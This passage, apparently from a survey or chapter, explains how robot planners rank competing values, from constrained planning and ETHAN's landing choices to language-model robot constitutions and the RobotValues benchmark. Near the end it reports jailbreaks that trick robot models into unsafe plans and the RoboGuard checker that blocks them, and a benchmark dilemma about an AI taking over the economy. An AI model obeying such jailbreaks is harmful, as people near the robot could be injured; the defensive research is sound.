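where V(π) is the value of policy π for the task, and ρ(π) is now a test that a policy either passes or fails. The "price of morality" is the largest difference, over all situations, between the value of the best policy and the value of the best policy that passes:

ψ = max over s of |V_moral(s) − V_best(s)|

With a limit of 0.002 expected injuries, the supply truck can take the village road without delay. A limit of 0.0011 rules out that road and adds three hours to the trip. The commander can then consider whether reducing expected injuries by 0.0002 is worth the delay.

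Svegliato and colleagues tried several versions of the test on a simulated self-driving car making three trips across a city. One version forbids certain states. Another penalizes each neglected duty and limits the expected total penalty. The table shows the loss in task value, which depends on travel time, compared with a car under no ethical constraint.

| Requirement | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
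|---|---|---|---|
| Never speed | 14.6% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Also slow down among many pedestrians | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Duties, total penalty up to 3 | 16.1% | 16.5% | 24.3% |
| Duties, total penalty up to 9 | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Copy cautious drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.9% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

The penalty for meeting the same requirement can vary widely between trips. Avoiding highways and crowded places carried a penalty of 30 percent on the third trip and 94 percent on the second. A developer who measured only the third trip would badly underestimate how large the penalty can be.

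The forbidden-state version allows no chance of entering a forbidden state. A simulated car can meet that standard because its designers decide what can happen. The supply truck always has some chance of hitting someone, so the same standard would rule out every trip. The version with duties permits some risk, but it adds all the penalties together and limits only the total. In the experiment, the car had a duty to drive carefully and a duty not to hold up traffic by dawdling, so it could drive more carelessly if it dawdled less and still stay within the limit. Giving safety its own limit would prevent that trade.

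Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven planning and robotics experts to program the same requirements in two ways. When the experts wrote them as a separate constraint, every policy met them and was as fast as possible. When they adjusted the car's rewards instead, most policies either broke the requirements or were needlessly slow. Writing the constraint took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for adjusting the rewards. The sample was small, and one of the requirements, "at most once in expectation", is the kind of limit the constraint was designed to express.

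### Who may set the tolerated harm

Under Wongpiromsarn's scheme, a regulator can write the rulebook and a system designer can then add the risk measures and thresholds. This gives the designer a great deal of power over the result. In her driving example, three different maneuvers ranked first depending on the designer's choices, even though the rules and their order stayed the same. A regulator who cares about the result should therefore also set the measure and the threshold for harm to people.

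Setting the threshold means deciding how many people may be hurt. At 0.002 expected injuries per trip, an army that makes 1,000 trips a month could injure two people a month even if every truck followed its rules. The people who live along the route have the most to lose, and an engineer has no authority to accept the risk for them. Svegliato and colleagues urge developers to seek continual feedback from the people who deal with the system and to document the system's moral requirements and limits. For the truck, that documentation should state the threshold as injuries per year as well as per trip.

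A limit per trip also depends on what counts as a trip. Huemer points out that two actions can each fall below a threshold while the pair exceeds it. Two runs down the village road, with 0.0012 expected injuries each, are both acceptable under a threshold of 0.002, but a planner that schedules them as one mission gets 0.0024, which is over the limit. The danger to the village is the same either way, so whether the runs are acceptable should not depend on how the software groups them.

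*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) answers this kind of objection by arguing that moral constraints protect individual people, so risks to different people need not be added up. On that view, two runs past two different villages can both be acceptable. The risks from two runs past the same house still add up for the family inside, so a robot would need to keep a running total of the risk to them. The argument supports a limit on each person's risk better than it supports having no other limit. An army that spread its routes over enough villages could keep each person's risk tiny and still injure many people.

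Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that ignoring possibilities below a threshold makes the decision depend on how someone divides them. An engineer could exploit this by replacing one rule on harm to people with separate rules for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, each with a threshold of 0.002. The truck could then cause 0.006 expected injuries and score zero on all three. A monthly limit on total harm, set by whoever is responsible for the whole fleet, would close this loophole and the one about grouping trips.

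### When the probabilities are wrong

All these methods take the probabilities as given. Svegliato and colleagues warn that a system's ethical compliance is only as good as its model of the world. Wray and Zilberstein, in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, extend the use of slack to robots that can't fully observe their situation, but these robots still need probabilities for what they can't see.

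Thresholds make some estimation errors harmless. To confirm that the hill road has 0.0010 injuries per trip and the village road 0.0012, the army would need hundreds of thousands of trips on each. Without a threshold, the planner chooses the hill road because of a difference too small to measure in practice. With a threshold of 0.002, it needs only estimates accurate enough to show that both figures are below 0.002. The dangerous error is an estimate below the threshold when the true figure is above it. If the village road's true figure is 0.0024 but its estimate is below 0.002, the truck will use that road every day and record no violation.

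An engineer can check how large an error in the estimated probability would change the decision. The average favors gambling on the river track as long as the chance of a closed bridge is below one in six. The planner estimated one in ten, so a moderate underestimate would reverse the choice. The mean of the worst tenth of outcomes favors the quarry road whenever that chance exceeds one in 60, so that choice would stay the same even if the estimate were five times too high.

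A cautious designer can compare the threshold with a pessimistic estimate instead of the most likely one. After 1,500 trips through the village under similar conditions without an injury, a standard calculation gives 95 percent confidence that the true injury rate is below 0.002 per trip. After only 100 such trips, it gives the same confidence that the rate is below about 0.03. A new route would therefore fail the test at first, even if it was safe, and if every route were new, the truck would be ranking them by unreliable estimates. The army could fill part of the gap with simulations, or keep a driver aboard until the record was long enough.

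## Changing the order of values with the situation

A pharmacy could give its delivery robot a fixed ranking that puts the ban on driving in the bicycle lane above punctuality. This works well when the robot is delivering cough syrup. If roadworks block the sidewalk, the robot waits and the syrup arrives 20 minutes late. But if the robot is carrying a heart medicine that the patient must take within half an hour, the same ranking puts the patient in danger. Reversing the order would get the heart medicine there on time, but the robot would then also break the ban to deliver cough syrup on time.

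An engineer can sometimes solve this without changing the order, by adding a third rule, against harming people, above the other two. The robot then uses the lane for heart medicine, because a delay would harm the patient, but not for cough syrup. This is the better remedy where it works, because punctuality mattered in the emergency only for the patient's health. But the world model must then predict how a delay will affect a patient the robot has never seen. Often the robot's only information will be that the pharmacist marked the order "urgent". A designer can use that label to rank punctuality above the ordinance for urgent orders and below it for ordinary ones.

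### The least unethical plan

Society expects human pilots to make this kind of switch. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues point out in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* that a pilot will disregard the Rules of the Air, the traffic code for aircraft, to save a life. Dennis and Fisher, with Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster, designed an agent called ETHAN to give an uncrewed aircraft a similar ability, and developed the idea further in a 2016 article.

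*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes an agent that uses ethical ranking as a fallback for exceptional circumstances. In normal flight, the agent uses stored plans that its programmers have already checked against the Rules of the Air. When no stored plan applies, or the plan it has tried isn't working, it requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent carries out the least unethical plan and doesn't repeat a plan that has already failed for the same goal.

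The agent's "ethical policy" lists concerns in order of seriousness, with ties allowed. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) gives the order from the 2016 article, in which harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft itself and damaging property.

Such general concerns mean different things at different moments. Moving ten meters to the left may endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air. Each phase of flight therefore has its own ranked list of concrete outcomes to avoid. When another aircraft approaches head-on, breaking either of two Rules of the Air has rank 2, hitting an object has rank 3 and hitting an aircraft has rank 4. One of those two rules requires a right turn, but the aircraft may turn left if turning right would cause a collision, because the programmers put the rule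 on the same list as the collision and gave it a lower rank.

To compare two plans, the agent starts with the most serious violations. If nᵢ(p) is the number of concerns of rank i that plan p violates, then

p is more ethical than q if nᵢ(p) < nᵢ(q) at the highest rank i where the two numbers differ

In the 2016 article's main example, the aircraft has to make an emergency landing and may have up to four sites to choose from.

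| Landing site | What landing there risks | Concern violated |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | nothing | none |
| Empty public road | damage to infrastructure | property |
| Field with overhead power lines | damage to infrastructure and objects on the ground | property |
| Field with people in it | harm to people | people |

The aircraft lands in the empty field if it can. Otherwise, it lands on the road or in the field with power lines, and it lands among people only if it has no other site. The researchers used formal verification to check its choice for every combination of sites.

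The policy ranks the road and the power lines equally because, unlike a rulebook, it does not measure how badly a rule is violated. Scraping a road sign and cutting off a town's electricity each count as one violation of "do not damage property".

### Defining a value conflict

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, give an exact definition of a value conflict. They start with a set of values Ω, a description γ of how the robot's actions change the world, and a starting situation s₀. Each value is a statement in linear temporal logic, such as "the robot never does anything dangerous" or "the robot eventually reaches its destination". If Sat(Ω, π, s₀, γ) is the set of values that plan π satisfies, the robot faces a conflict when

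Sat(Ω, π, s₀, γ) ≠ Ω for every plan π

In other words, no plan of any length satisfies all the values. Grandi and colleagues call this a "moral conflict" even when some of the values are as minor as closing doors.

Some conflicts between values depend on the starting situation, as when roadworks block the sidewalk, and only these call for a ranking. Others arise in any starting situation because of what the robot's actions do. For example, a robot with noisy motors can't satisfy both "move at some point" and "never make a noise", though a designer might fit quieter motors. A third kind would remain whatever the robot could do, because the values contradict each other, as "always keep the door open" and "close the door at some point" do. In that case, the designer should correct the list of values.

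Grandi and colleagues offer two ways to compare plans that satisfy different values. In the qualitative comparison, one plan is better than another if it satisfies all the same values and at least one more. In the quantitative comparison, the better plan is the one that satisfies more values. Both comparisons also work when the designer sorts the values into levels with strict priority.

In one example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds a person blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which delays it, or sound a loud horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theater. The robot has two values, avoiding danger (level 1) and not annoying people (level 2), and two goals, reaching its destination and doing so without delay. A setting called the "degree of morality" determines where the goals rank among the values.

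| Setting | Order of priority | Far from the theater | Near the theater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | danger, annoyance, goals | ask | ask |
| 2 | danger, goals, annoyance | horn | ask |
| 1 | goals, danger, annoyance | horn | horn |

For a routine delivery, the hospital can use setting 3. For an urgent delivery to surgery, it can switch to setting 2, and the robot will then use its horn in the corridors but not beside the theater. Grandi and colleagues recommend ruling out setting 1 for this robot so that its goals can never outrank the ban on danger.

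This is a tidy way to change an order, but it assumes a very simple world. Each action has one certain result, the robot knows its surroundings, and nothing changes except through its actions. Each value is either satisfied or not, so a ten-second delay counts the same as an hour-long one. Even then, finding out whether a conflict exists is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case, though comparing two plans the robot already has is quick. Grandi and colleagues left tests on robots to future work.

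### Brake failure on the runway

Dennis and colleagues also describe an uncrewed aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for takeoff. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. The runway has lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The agent ranks damage to its own aircraft as 1, hitting airport hardware as 2, hitting a person as 3 and hitting a crewed aircraft as 4. The planner offers three routes.

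| Route | Concerns at risk, with rank | Concerns respected |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) | 2 of 4 |
| Turn right | own aircraft (1), person (3) | 2 of 4 |
| Continue straight on | crewed aircraft (4) | 3 of 4 |

ETHAN turns left, because the worst thing it risks there is breaking some lights.

Suppose a designer hasn't decided how to rank the four concerns and puts them all on one level. Under the quantitative comparison, going straight satisfies three values and either turn satisfies only two, so the aircraft heads for the crewed plane. Counting treats a runway light as equal to an aircraft full of people, which hides the missing ranking. The qualitative comparison keeps all three routes, because none of them satisfies everything that another does and more. This is less decisive but safer, since the unresolved choice shows the designer that the concerns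 still need to be ranked.

The number of broken values also depends on how the designer divides the list. If "do not hit a crewed aircraft" became three values, for the crew, the passengers and the aircraft, going straight on would break three values and each turn would break only two. If the designer puts the four original concerns on separate levels in ETHAN's order, both of Grandi and colleagues' comparisons also result in a left turn. The disagreement therefore comes more from the missing ranking than from the logic.

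Even a complete ranking can be written down incorrectly. The program printed for this case numbers the concerns in the reverse order from the text, with the agent's own aircraft at 4 and the crewed aircraft at 1. Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turns left, so this may be only a printing error. But an engineer who combined those numbers with the rule in the text would build an aircraft that flew straight on.

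### Values in layers

*Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) describes the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS), in which the designer sorts values into layers, called strata. Higher layers have strict priority over lower ones. The designer marks each action +1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it goes against it and 0 if it has no effect, and can choose among methods for comparing values of similar importance.

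Badea takes an example from Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in artificial intelligence and law. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without it. Carla, who is also diabetic, has insulin in her house, and Hal can take some without her permission.

| Action | Hal's life | Carla's life | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the insulin | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it | −1 | +1 | +1 |

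If Hal's life is the only value in the top layer, Hal takes the insulin. If both lives share the top layer and the software adds up the marks, each action scores 0 there. The choice then depends on property, so Hal leaves the insulin.

Suppose, though, that Carla has a spare supply, so her life is not at stake. Her column becomes 0 for both actions, taking the insulin scores +1 in the top layer, and Hal takes it. Only the facts have changed, not the order of values. Engineers should check whether new facts alone can account for a different choice before they build a mechanism to reorder values, because new facts are easier to verify than a new moral ranking.

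When a value's importance varies with the situation, MARS can weight the values within a layer differently. ETHAN, the agent of Dennis and colleagues, can also group concerns into ranked layers because its policy allows ties. Badea presents MARS's layers as an advance on ETHAN because they need no total order of values, but this overstates the difference. MARS does add a choice of ways to compare actions within a layer, including sums, weights and counts of the values an action goes against. That choice can reverse the result, so it needs as much justification as the layers do.

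### Arguments between stakeholders

Other methods derive the decision from a dispute between its stakeholders. Formal argumentation represents each reason for or against an action as an argument and records which arguments attack which. A set of arguments is acceptable if its members don't attack each other and the set counterattacks every argument that attacks a member. In Bench-Capon's version, each argument promotes a value, and an attack fails if the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacker's.

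Beishui Liao, Pere Pardo, Marija Slavkovik and Leendert van der Torre used this approach to design the Jiminy adviser, a component that recommends what an autonomous system should do. It holds a separate set of norms for each stakeholder, such as the manufacturer, the user and the legal authorities. It first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments settle the question. If they don't, it combines their norms, which can produce arguments that no single stakeholder could make alone. If that doesn't settle it either, it applies rules about which stakeholder should prevail in the situation.

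In the delivery robot example, the city's argument is that the robot must stay out of the bicycle lane because the ordinance bans it, while the patient's is that the robot must use the lane because the heart medicine is due. Each argument attacks the other, so neither prevails.

Suppose the city's norms make an exception for medical emergencies, but the city does not know what is in the bag. The doctor's norms classify a late dose of this medicine as an emergency but do not cover bicycle lanes. Combining the two sets of norms produces a new argument, that this is an emergency and the ban does not apply. This argument attacks the city's argument and nothing attacks it in turn, so it defends the patient's argument and the robot uses the lane. If the bag held cough syrup, the doctor's norms would not support the new argument.

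If the city had made no exception, the adviser would need its last step, which applies a rule about who prevails in which situation. The rule might put the doctor ahead of the city when a patient is in danger and the city ahead otherwise. Someone must write that rule, so the method still needs a ranking, but of people instead of values. It also leaves out anyone whose norms nobody has entered, such as the cyclists in this dispute.

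### When SLEEC rules clash

Townsend and colleagues write the changing priorities into the SLEEC rules themselves. They use a "decision ladder", a diagram psychologists use to map how people make decisions, to work out which principle should prevail. On the way up the ladder, the care robot receives an alert that a dose is due, gathers information and identifies the situation. At the top, people compare the options with the goals they want the robot to serve. On the way down, the chosen goal becomes a target, then tasks, then detailed procedures. The robot can handle the lower rungs, but doctors, nurses, carers and patients are supposed to settle the priorities at the top in advance.

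The ladder for a refused dose has four ways down, and each becomes a rule.

| Medicine | Situation | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | high urgency | give the medicine and call support immediately |
| Critical | moderate or low urgency | hold off for two hours, then do the same |
| Not critical | fewer than ten refusals in a row | do not give it, and count the refusal |
| Not critical | tenth refusal | call support and restart the count |

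Preventing harm therefore prevails for insulin, and autonomy prevails for a vitamin tablet until the user has refused it ten times.

The coded rules differ from the written ones in two ways. The written two-hour delay covers moderate and low urgency, but the code applies it only to low urgency, so the robot would have to act within a minute on a medicine of moderate urgency. The written rule also requires the robot to wait the full two hours, whereas the code requires it to act "within" two hours, so it could return after five minutes and interrupt a user who wanted to finish breakfast.

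Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that a team will find every exception. They had not yet gathered stakeholders' views for the ladder, so its priorities are their own illustration. They also warn against always ranking harm above autonomy, because preventing a slight harm may require a serious intrusion. Their first rule raises this problem. Many legal systems let a competent adult refuse even life-saving treatment, so a robot that gives the medicine anyway might be breaking the law. Calling support without giving the medicine would be easier to defend.

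### Objections and replies

The first difficulty with all these methods is that the number of exceptions grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts about a situation combine into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible situations, which is more than any committee will discuss. A team can reduce the number by allowing only a few contexts, as Dennis and colleagues do with phases of flight, and by using explicit ethical reasoning only when ordinary plans fail. Neither measure helps with an exception that nobody thought of. The robot then follows its usual order of values, so that order should have acceptable results even when it is wrong for the situation.

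Critics also object that the designer's moral theory is built into the software. Dennis and Fisher describe a failure in a simulated smart home that was supposed to evacuate its occupants in a fire at night. They had programmed it with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other conditions, forbids using a harm as the means to a good. The designers had given "lights on" a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the small harm was a means to the good, and the software ruled out the evacuation. Adding the two values would have given 9 and allowed it.

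Every ranking of values contains a moral theory, including a fixed ranking or a weighted sum, and an explicit theory is easier to inspect. This is a better argument for explicit rules than the one supporters often give, that the people affected can read and approve the theory before anyone installs it. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to show that approval isn't enough, because each line looked reasonable, yet the designers themselves missed the consequence and could not agree on how to fix it.

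The objection about predictability is more serious. Cyclists can no longer count on a clear lane if delivery robots may change their priorities. People can also exploit these changes. For example, a pharmacy that pays a penalty for late deliveries has a reason to mark every order urgent.

Limiting which orders a robot can use, and who can make it change between them, solves much of this. The blood robot has only two permitted orders, and its ban on danger comes first in both, so hospital staff can learn what to expect. The supply truck's commander could rank avoiding delay above avoiding exposure when a soldier is wounded, but could not move either above the protection of hospitals. For the delivery robot, the doctor rather than the pharmacy could supply the "urgent" label, and the city could inspect a log of its use. *Formal Raising* (2026) combines a configurable priority structure with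 explanations of how the software resolves conflicts, and such explanations would make the log more useful.

There is little evidence on whether these methods match human judgment. Badea used MARS to reproduce the results of earlier machine ethics programs by selecting a suitable way of comparing actions. This suggests that MARS is flexible, but its ability to reproduce several different answers is no reason to trust any one of them. Dennis and colleagues based their aviation scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, who are too few to represent pilots in general.

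In 2022, Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues studied more directly how people judge a change of priorities. They asked participants when it is acceptable to cut in line, in a range of scenarios, and built a model of how the answers varied. Their findings support the idea that people adjust a rule to the situation, but waiting in line is very different from operating on a runway.

Human judgment is also an inconsistent standard. Dennis and Fisher note that people disagree about trolley problems, in which someone must choose who dies, and that small changes in how a case is presented can change their answers. A robot that agrees with the majority in a survey may do so only because of how the question was worded. Still, if most experienced pilots would reject a plan that the agent ranks first, its designers have good reason to reconsider the order of its values.

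## Giving a ranking in words to robots run by language models

An engineer could also write the delivery robot's ranking as a sentence: "Don't endanger anyone, stay out of the bicycle lane unless the order is urgent, and otherwise be on time." For decades, no robot could have used such a sentence. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes what roboticists said in 2009 about building Asimov's laws into robots: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Some robots now run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text and often images. These models accept rules in ordinary English as part of their input.

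In these robots, a language model is the planner. Google DeepMind released one such model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on July 30, 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that the model takes in live video and speech, works out the steps of a task and hands each step to a second model, which turns images and words into motor commands. DeepMind announced its newest model of this second kind, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on November 10 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*).

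The NIST planner drafts several plans, and the value judgment module gives each one a score that an engineer can look up afterwards. A language model can go straight from the request to a single plan. If it compares speed with someone's safety, it does so within a calculation involving billions of numbers, none of which is labeled "safety". The engineer can ask the model for its reasons, but the answer is more generated text and may not match what produced the plan.

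### Training, instructions or a separate checker

Developers can also train the model on the values. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes how DeepMind trained its planning models further on questions about safe and unsafe actions. On similar tests, the robot model then performed about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model. This suggests that adapting the model to robots didn't make it less safe, but it isn't evidence that the extra training made it safer. Values learned in training apply even when nobody mentions them, but a commander can't read them, and changing their order requires retraining the model.

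A second option is to put a list of written rules in front of every request. Sermanet and colleagues call such a list a "constitution". The commander can read it and change it in a minute. However, the rules only influence what the model produces. A program with strict priority compares the plans rule by rule, whereas a model given the same ranking in words may not follow it.

The third arrangement adds a checker, which examines each proposed plan before the robot acts, much as Arkin's ethical governor did. The checker can be ordinary code or another call to a language model. In one example from Sermanet and colleagues, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model reports that this would break the rule on fire hazards and proposes turning off the stove first. If the planner and the checker are the same model, though, they may make the same mistake.

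In all three arrangements, simpler software still controls the robot's body. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes layers of protection that run from reasoning about common-sense hazards down to collision avoidance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese because none is a perfect barrier alone. For example, a force limit can stop an arm from crushing a guest's hand but not from serving peanuts to a guest who is allergic to them.

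The model may also trigger the physical safeguards. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume only once the area is clear. A designer should also keep an independent proximity sensor, since the model might fail to detect the person. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the official description of the model's uses and limits, tells users not to use it for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transportation, which rules out both the medication robot and the supply truck.

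### Google DeepMind's robot constitutions

DeepMind's first robot constitution was short enough for people to write by hand. *AutoRT* (2024) describes a system in which a large model proposed tasks for each robot based on its surroundings, so that one person could supervise three to five robots. The developers put the constitution in the model's instructions and had the model critique the proposed tasks against it. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a handwritten list can't cover the many rare ways a household task can go wrong.

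They therefore had software generate both the rules and the test questions for a benchmark called ASIMOV (unrelated to DARPA's program of the same name). Given an ordinary picture of a home or office, a model proposes a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change. The first model then invents several situations that fit the new picture. For each situation, it writes desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions, along with rules that would prevent the undesirable ones. For example, picking up a chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Other questions come from hospital injury reports and from ethical dilemmas, some based on science fiction.

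The researchers assemble the rules into constitutions and revise them automatically. One method uses counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a situation that can reveal where a rule needs qualifying. The SLEEC workshops look for exceptions in a similar way, but with nurses and lawyers. Revision tended to make the rules more general, and it raised one generated constitution's agreement with human judgments from 68.7 to 80.6 percent.

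With a generated constitution, the model at best agreed with people on 84.3 percent of questions, a higher rate than with human-written constitutions or none. The generated constitutions may have had an advantage over the human-written ones, because the same process produced both them and many of the questions. Sermanet and colleagues recognized that generated questions could contain hidden biases and collected another 159 instructions by hand.

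The length of a constitution also matters. A very short one depends more on the underlying model being well-intended. Sermanet and colleagues found that a long, prescriptive one held up better when the model was compromised. They don't recommend a universal constitution, because laws and customs differ.

These scores are weak evidence of how well a constitution ranks rules. Most questions are about whether a single instruction is undesirable, so a constitution can score well without specifying which of two rules takes priority. Some dilemmas offer a choice, but the choice is not always difficult. For example, an AI that has to make paper clips can either take over the world economy or use a reasonable amount of resources.

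*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a later version of the benchmark that adds video and limits specific to a robot's body, such as how much force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, every major model tested broke at least 30 percent of these limits when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all of which now have successors.

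In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The announcement describes the tests but gives no scores. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, added in November, covers attempts to trick a robot into obeying unsafe commands. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports Google's own figure of 99.5 percent resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. High resistance to tricks does not show that a robot would rank two legitimate values in the right order.

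### How RobotValues was made

*ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested the ranking itself with a benchmark of 8,707 household scenes, each with a picture, a short description and about seven actions the robot could take next. In one scene, someone has spilled water in a hallway where a woman is crouching in tears. The robot can dry the floor so that nobody slips, or comfort her.

The researchers generated the scenes with language models, partly because collecting pictures from real homes would invade people's privacy. To vary the scenes, they based each one on a respondent to the World Values Survey, which covered 64 countries, and assigned it a room and a time of day. A model wrote a situation in which reasonable people could disagree about what the robot should do. It then proposed 17 actions, each meant to favor a different value, such as privacy, efficiency or obeying the owner.

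Next, a model described how each affected person might react to each action, and the researchers used those reactions to label the value the action favored. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's point of view, without showing the robot, so the test would not depend on a particular machine.

About 54 percent of the 16,000 planned scenes passed the filters. An automated judge rejected 3,080 scenarios, mostly because they were unrealistic, incoherent or inconsistent with the survey respondent, and later rejected 2,085 pictures. One of the researchers then spent about 30 hours reviewing the remaining pictures and removed another 1,366. Most of the other losses came from checks on the actions and their labels.

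Han and colleagues compared the automated judge's decisions with their own on about 100 samples at each of four stages. The judge's F1 score, which is 1 when it accepts exactly the samples that people accept, averaged between 0.88 and 0.98 on individual criteria, but only 0.68 on whether a scenario passed all of them. It therefore probably accepted some scenarios that the researchers would have rejected, or rejected some that they would have accepted.

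The filters also removed actions that ignored a major safety problem. This makes the remaining choices closer, but as a result the benchmark can't test whether a model would let an owner's order outweigh a serious danger.

### What the models chose, and whether instructions changed it

Han and colleagues tested ten models that roboticists use. They first asked each model to choose the most appropriate action, five times per scene with the actions in a different order. To summarize the choices, they gave each value i a strength w, such that

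P(i chosen over j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If safety had a strength of 3 and privacy a strength of 1, the model would choose safety in 75 percent of the choices between them. Safety and accommodating people's routines consistently scored high. Privacy and the security of sensitive information scored low in most models, which is a worrying default for a robot with cameras in a bedroom.

The researchers then told each model to put a particular value first. In "matched" cases, the model's default choice already favored that value, while in "conflicting" cases, following the instruction meant departing from the default.

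| Model | Correct when matched | Correct when conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.8% | 18.5% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 71.8% | 13.4% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 78.7% | 17.6% |
| Molmo2-8B | 76.3% | 19.6% |
| Molmo2-ER | 70.9% | 20.4% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 69.1% | 19.7% |
| InternVL3-2B | 65.3% | 16.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.7% | 24.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.3% | 20.7% |
| RLDX-1-VLM | 72.9% | 21.9% |
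| Random choice | about 35% | about 20% |

In conflicting cases, the models were right 19 percent of the time on average, slightly worse than random choice. The instruction may still have had some effect, since a model that always repeated its default would score zero in these cases. But a resident who told one of these robots to put her privacy first in such a case would usually get either the action it would have chosen anyway or another wrong one.

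To test whether the models failed because they couldn't identify which action favored which value, Han and colleagues asked them to name the value behind each action. Even where a model answered correctly, it followed the conflicting instruction only 16 to 29 percent of the time.

Training the Qwen model on 70 percent of the scenes helped much more, raising its accuracy in conflicting cases on unseen scenes from 18 to 78 percent. The model learned to put first whichever value the user named, as a commander would need, rather than follow a fixed order of values. However, the unseen scenes came from the same process as the training scenes. On a separate set of written questions about values, accuracy rose only from 48 to 53.5 percent.

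The results may not apply to the largest models. Eight of the ten models have between 2 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Han and colleagues considered testing DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 but found it impractical because of the expense and limits on use. They also named only one value at a time, so the test does not show whether a model could follow a full ranking of five or six.

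### Words and code compared

The main advantage of a ranking in words is that it can cover situations nobody listed in advance. Suppose a storm brings a power line down across the sidewalk. A coded rule helps a delivery robot respond safely only if someone thought of power lines and gave the robot a way to detect them. A language model told "don't endanger anyone" may recognize the danger from its general knowledge and call for help.

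A drawback of ranking values in words is that the wording can change the decision. Han and colleagues repeated their test with specific descriptions, such as protecting an item labeled for someone with an allergy, in place of broad names such as "safety". Accuracy in conflicting cases rose for all ten models, by 2.5 to 8 percentage points. A narrower description can also change which actions count as correct, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Still, renaming a rule in a model's instructions might change which road the truck takes, which wouldn't happen if an engineer renamed a rule in a rulebook.

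A ranking in words is less useful for decisions a robot must make quickly. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* found that smaller models and those given less computing time usually judged safety less accurately. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2, which DeepMind designed for fast responses, locates a key event in a video with an average error of 0.96 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 meters per second covers about 1.3 meters in that time. A ranking in words can therefore help a robot choose a route or an errand, but the NIST levels that plan half a second ahead or less need coded limits.

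Code is also easier to prove correct. Testers could check ETHAN's landing choices and the short submarine missions exhaustively. Nobody can list every picture and sentence that a language model might receive, so developers can only test samples. Functional-safety standards set a demanding target for such tests. At the lowest level of one standard, IEC 61508, a rarely needed safety function must fail less than one time in ten when it is needed. Models that broke 30 percent of the constraints in a benchmark fell well short of that, although a benchmark error is not the same as an accident.

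Robots running the same model can also fail in the same way at the same moment, as the forum post *open questions in physical ai safety* points out. A mistake in a coded rule affects the whole fleet too, but an engineer can find the faulty line and correct it.

### Letting the model interpret and the code decide

The RobotValues results suggest that a designer could ask the model only for labels and leave the choice to code, since the models often failed to pick the right action even when they could name its value. For the supply truck, the model would estimate from the camera pictures how many people each route endangers and how long the truck would be on protected ground. A rulebook would then use these estimates to compare the routes. The commander could change the ranking without relying on the model to follow it. The estimates are the weak point, because a model that mistakes a clinic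 for a warehouse would wrongly count no people at risk there.

RoboGuard, which Zachary Ravichandran, Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania presented in 2025, combines a language model with conventional software. The language model, which is kept apart from the user's requests, receives general safety rules and a description of the robot's surroundings. It turns the rules into precise constraints in temporal logic, so "don't block emergency exits" might become a ban on stopping at two particular doors. Conventional software then checks the robot's proposed plan against these constraints and changes it if necessary.

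The researchers tested RoboGuard against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent, without making the robot worse at safe tasks. This is strong evidence for keeping the checker away from the person giving the orders. But the logic guarantees only that the plan obeys the constraints, so if the language model overlooks a third exit, the software will enforce an incomplete list.

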